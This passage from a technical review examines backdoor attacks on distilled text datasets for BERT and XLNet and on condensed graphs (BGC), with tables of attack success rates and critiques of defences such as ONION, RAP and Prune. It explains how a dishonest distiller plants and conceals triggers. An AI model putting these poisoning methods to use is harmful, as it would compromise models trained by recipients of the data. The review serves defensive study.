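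The MRPC results are weak evidence. BERT's accuracy with DwAL was 0.684 with or without the backdoor, and about 68.4% of the pairs in MRPC's development set are paraphrases. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would do equally well on that set.

Heavy compression didn't weaken the attack. With DwAL and a single synthetic example per class, the attack success rate against BERT was at least 0.997 on all four tasks. Similarly, DoorPing still worked on image data when performance matching was used to distil it to one image per class.

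### Defences for text

Chen and colleagues tested three defences that work on the text itself:

- ONION deletes words that make a sentence much less probable according to a language model, since an inserted trigger word often looks out of place.
- SCPD paraphrases each text into a different sentence structure, which may remove the trigger.
- RAP inserts a rare word chosen to lower the model's confidence in the target class. Confidence drops for ordinary text but tends to hold up when a trigger is present, much as in STRIP.

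The table gives their results for BERT. Each cell shows the CTA, then the ASR.

| Task and distillation method | No defence | ONION | SCPD | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, DwAL | 0.906, 1.000 | 0.887, 0.904 | 0.854, 0.872 | 0.882, 0.876 |
| SST-2, DwAL | 0.744, 0.997 | 0.731, 0.885 | 0.702, 0.823 | 0.724, 0.815 |
| SST-2, DiLM | 0.749, 0.913 | 0.715, 0.849 | 0.694, 0.794 | 0.707, 0.769 |
| QNLI, DwAL | 0.850, 1.000 | 0.832, 0.925 | 0.795, 0.843 | 0.812, 0.884 |
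| MRPC, DwAL | 0.684, 1.000 | 0.653, 0.917 | 0.642, 0.859 | 0.652, 0.835 |
| MRPC, DiLM | 0.676, 0.916 | 0.651, 0.856 | 0.649, 0.800 | 0.639, 0.778 |

Across BERT and XLNet, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 4 to 11 percentage points, SCPD by 8 to 17 and RAP by 11 to 18. None of them brought the ASR below 0.769. On SST-2 with DwAL, a clean BERT had an ASR of 0.453, so RAP removed only about a third of the backdoor's effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods defends effectively, and these figures support this conclusion.

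Data distilled with DwAL contain no words to delete or paraphrase, so ONION and SCPD must have worked as run-time filters on the texts sent to the trained model. The results therefore don't show how well a recipient could find a backdoor by examining distilled text.

Chen and colleagues also tried two defences that work on the model. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 0.83 and 1.88, all below its threshold, but they again report no values for clean models to compare these with. The results for neural attention distillation are harder to believe. They report accuracies between 0.08 and 0.17 on the two-class tasks, where guessing gives about 0.5. Reversing every answer of a model with an accuracy of 0.084 would raise its accuracy to 0.916, far better than the original, so these can hardly be ordinary accuracies.

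### Reading the distilled text

With DiLM, a recipient can read the distilled dataset, check that each label fits its sentence and look for words that recur unusually often. Suppose a word appears in 1% of ordinary film reviews but in four of the 20 distilled reviews labelled "positive". That would happen in about one in 23,000 random samples. Distilled sentences aren't a random sample, because the method favours informative ones, and "wonderful" might recur without anyone having planted it. But a person can usually tell "wonderful" from an odd word that has nothing to do with films. A customer who still has the original reviews can also search them for similar sentences and compare the labels.

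None of this works on embeddings. A recipient could look up the real word nearest to each one, but even a clean dataset may then read as nonsense. The recipient is left with statistical comparisons and tests on the trained model, as with distilled images.

A trigger can still go unnoticed in readable text, however. *Attention Hijacking* describes an attack on text distillation that uses the attention labels to control what the recipient's network attends to. When the trigger was a word that belongs to the subject, such as "film" in reviews, the ASR was above 99% and clean accuracy rose. A recipient of plain sentences wouldn't use attention labels, but an attacker could choose an equally ordinary trigger word for readable text, and a word count would then show nothing unusual.

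A possible defence against this attack is to discard the attention labels and train only on the embeddings and class labels. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and the attacker could still put a backdoor in the embeddings. Testing it would take little effort and would show how much of the attack depends on the attention labels.

An honest distiller who has the raw text could use defences from ordinary training. *BeDKD* (2025) fine-tunes a model on a small clean set with flipped labels, which destroys what the model has learned about ordinary text but leaves the backdoor intact. It then uses this model to identify poisoned examples, much as confusion training does for images. A second stage repairs the model, and the two stages together cut the ASR by 98% on conventionally poisoned datasets. Only the first stage would help before distillation, and the 98% reduction doesn't measure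 its effect alone.

### How graph condensation works

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, its features describe the paper's words, and its links are citations. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a paper's topic from its own features and those of the papers it links to.

Condensation replaces the original graph $\{A,X,Y\}$ with a much smaller one $\{A',X',Y'\}$, where $A$ records the links, $X$ the node features and $Y$ the labels. The algorithm can learn the links along with the features. GCond, the standard method, uses gradient matching. It compressed the 153,932 training nodes of a Reddit dataset into 154 while keeping 95.3% of the original test performance. With a variant called GCond-X, the recipient trains a network without the learned links.

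### BGC

*Backdoor Graph Condensation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes BGC, an attack that a dishonest condensation service could carry out. The trigger is a small group of extra nodes, four by default. The attacker links it to selected nodes in the original graph and changes those nodes' labels to the target class.

The attacker chooses typical nodes that don't have too many links, because a wrong label on a well-connected node would affect many neighbours. (The selection rule as printed takes the nodes with the highest scores, but the score rises with distance from the cluster centre and with the number of links. It should presumably take the lowest.) On Reddit, 180 nodes were enough, about 0.1% of the training nodes. Each round of condensation then runs as follows:

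1. Train a stand-in for the recipient's network on the current condensed graph.
2. Adjust a trigger generator so that this network assigns nodes with triggers to the target class.
3. Generate a new trigger for each selected node and attach it in the original graph.
4. Update the condensed graph to match the poisoned original.

As in DoorPing, the trigger adapts to the synthetic data in every round, but the generator makes a different trigger for each node. The condensed graph contains no explicit trigger nodes because condensation mixes their influence into the synthetic nodes.

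Wu and colleagues tested BGC on four datasets with four condensation methods. The attack success rate was at least 95.5% in all 45 settings that ran, compared with less than 18% for clean models, and accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points.

The attack also worked on a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with an ASR of at least 95% on every dataset. This is puzzling because an MLP normally classifies each node from its own features and ignores the links, so attaching extra nodes shouldn't change its prediction. Perhaps the attack changed the input in some other way, or the MLP received features already mixed with those of neighbouring nodes. Wu and colleagues don't explain this result, and until someone does, the other success rates deserve some caution.

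### Defences tested against BGC

Wu and colleagues tested two defences. Prune removes the 20% of links whose end nodes have the least similar features. Randsmooth runs the network on several random parts of the graph and takes a vote. Each cell below shows the CTA, then the ASR, in per cent. The percentage after each dataset is the size of the condensed graph relative to the original.

| Condensation method and dataset | No defence | Prune | Randsmooth |
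|---|---|---|---|
| GCond, Cora, 2.6% | 80.7, 100.0 | 54.7, 65.1 | 78.7, 99.1 |
| GCond, Citeseer, 3.6% | 70.6, 100.0 | 40.4, 71.7 | 60.8, 98.7 |
| GCond, Flickr, 0.5% | 47.2, 100.0 | 40.9, 89.2 | 45.1, 88.0 |
| GCond, Reddit, 0.1% | 90.4, 100.0 | 40.5, 87.9 | 87.1, 100.0 |
| GCond-X, Cora, 2.6% | 78.1, 100.0 | 71.6, 67.7 | 75.5, 98.9 |
| GCond-X, Citeseer, 3.6% | 72.1, 100.0 | 60.1, 87.2 | 55.1, 81.4 |
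| GCond-X, Flickr, 0.5% | 45.2, 99.6 | 44.0, 70.1 | 45.8, 93.7 |
| GCond-X, Reddit, 0.1% | 89.1, 99.8 | 88.7, 92.8 | 89.6, 94.2 |

Randsmooth had little effect. Prune never brought the ASR below 65%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it fails while badly damaging accuracy. This is a fair description of the results for GCond, where accuracy fell by a larger proportion than the ASR in 10 of 12 settings, but with GCond-X the ASR fell by the larger proportion in 10 of 12. On Flickr, for example, Prune lowered GCond-X's ASR by 30 points and its accuracy by only about one point. An ASR of 70% is still dangerous, but the trade-off is much better than the paper's summary suggests.

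It is also unclear what Prune removed in GCond-X, since Wu and colleagues describe pruning the condensed graph and GCond-X doesn't use that graph's links. They may have pruned the test graph instead. If so, Prune acted as a run-time filter and cut some of the links between real nodes and their triggers.

Defenders could sensibly look for triggers in the graph given to the trained model. The condensed graph contains no explicit triggers, but the attacker must attach real trigger nodes to use the backdoor. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that trigger nodes resemble their neighbours less closely in their features than clean nodes do, most clearly when the attack puts no limit on the mismatch. BGC's generator has no such limit in its objective, so its triggers might stand out in the same way. An attacker could add such a limit, but in that paper's tests, even triggers designed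 to resemble their neighbours matched them less well than clean nodes matched theirs.

### Defences for an honest condenser

The more recent graph defences mostly need access to the poisoned training graph. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), for instance, the defender sees the whole graph and tries to identify the target class, the triggers and the nodes that carry them. An honest condenser could do this before condensation, but the recipient of a condensed graph couldn't.

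These two graph defences look for different signs of tampering. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* finds that trigger nodes have unusual features, embeddings and predicted probabilities, and removes anomalous nodes and links with a slight loss of accuracy. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) trains a detector to exploit a weakness of existing attacks, whose triggers are too similar to one another. Both sets of results come from ordinary GNN training, without condensation.

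Filters for graphs can also fail against an attacker who plans for them. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) studies molecules represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes. Rejecting chemically impossible molecules removed much of the effect of attacks designed without considering chemistry, but an attack designed to produce valid molecules remained effective.

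Whoever condenses the graph could also change the condensation algorithm. *RobGC* (2024) adapts condensation to graphs with unreliable links. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that RobGC offers limited protection when an attacker changes features or labels, and proposes MRGC to cover attacks on links, features and labels.

MRGC is based on the observation that condensation makes classification simpler. On the Cora citation network, three measures of complexity fell by an average of 89% after condensation. When Luo and colleagues attacked the original graph, the same measures rose by an average of 548% in the condensed one. MRGC therefore adds three penalties to the condensation objective. The first limits the graph's intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe its nodes:

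$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dim}}=\sqrt{\det(\Sigma+I)}\;\sum_i S(\alpha_i)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the synthetic nodes' features after two rounds of mixing with their neighbours, so the first factor grows as the nodes spread out in more directions. $S(\alpha_i)$ is large when nodes that lie close together differ in coordinate $i$. The second penalty smooths the boundaries between classes by limiting their curvature, and gives more weight to nodes that connect different parts of the graph. The third reduces the overlap between classes.

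Luo and colleagues report good results against attacks on links, features and labels. But the attacks they describe make models trained on the condensed graph less accurate, while BGC leaves accuracy almost unchanged. A backdoor may add only one simple rule to the data, which might barely raise these measures of complexity, so their defence may not work as well against backdoors.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the best hope against BGC is more robust GNNs or ways of training them. Luo and colleagues tried MedianGCN, a robust GNN, both during condensation and for training on the condensed graph. Under attack, it did worse than the standard method in both cases. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion but doesn't rule it out, because this wasn't a backdoor test either.

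The recipient's other option is to repair the trained network, but *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a backdoored GNN takes a lot of clean data and lowers accuracy.

### What carries over from images

As with images, it seems unsafe to rely on distillation to remove a backdoor from graph data. Wu and colleagues poisoned the original graph with GTA, an attack designed for ordinary GNN training, and then condensed it. This resembles the situation of an honest condenser with contaminated data. The attack worked well in some settings and failed in many others, as NaiveAttack did on images. Wu and colleagues were introducing a rival attack, which gave them no reason to exaggerate how often GTA survived. The text experiments include no comparable test.

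Wu and colleagues leave open how BGC would work for an attacker who controls only part of the graph or can't see the condensation process. They expect that an attacker who can't see the process would need a fixed trigger that survives condensation. GTA's partial success is therefore more relevant to an honest condenser than BGC's near-perfect success.

Digital signatures work just as well for text and graphs. For DwAL, the signature should cover the attention labels as well as the embeddings, and for a condensed graph it should cover the links.

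The largest gap is in input filtering. None of these studies filters poisoned text or a poisoned graph, distils what remains and measures the ASR of a model trained on the result. For graphs, the experiment would be fairly easy to set up by poisoning a graph with GTA, applying one of the newer filters and condensing what is left with GCond. Deleting suspect nodes has a drawback that deleting images doesn't, because each deletion also removes links and changes the information the GNN receives about neighbouring nodes.
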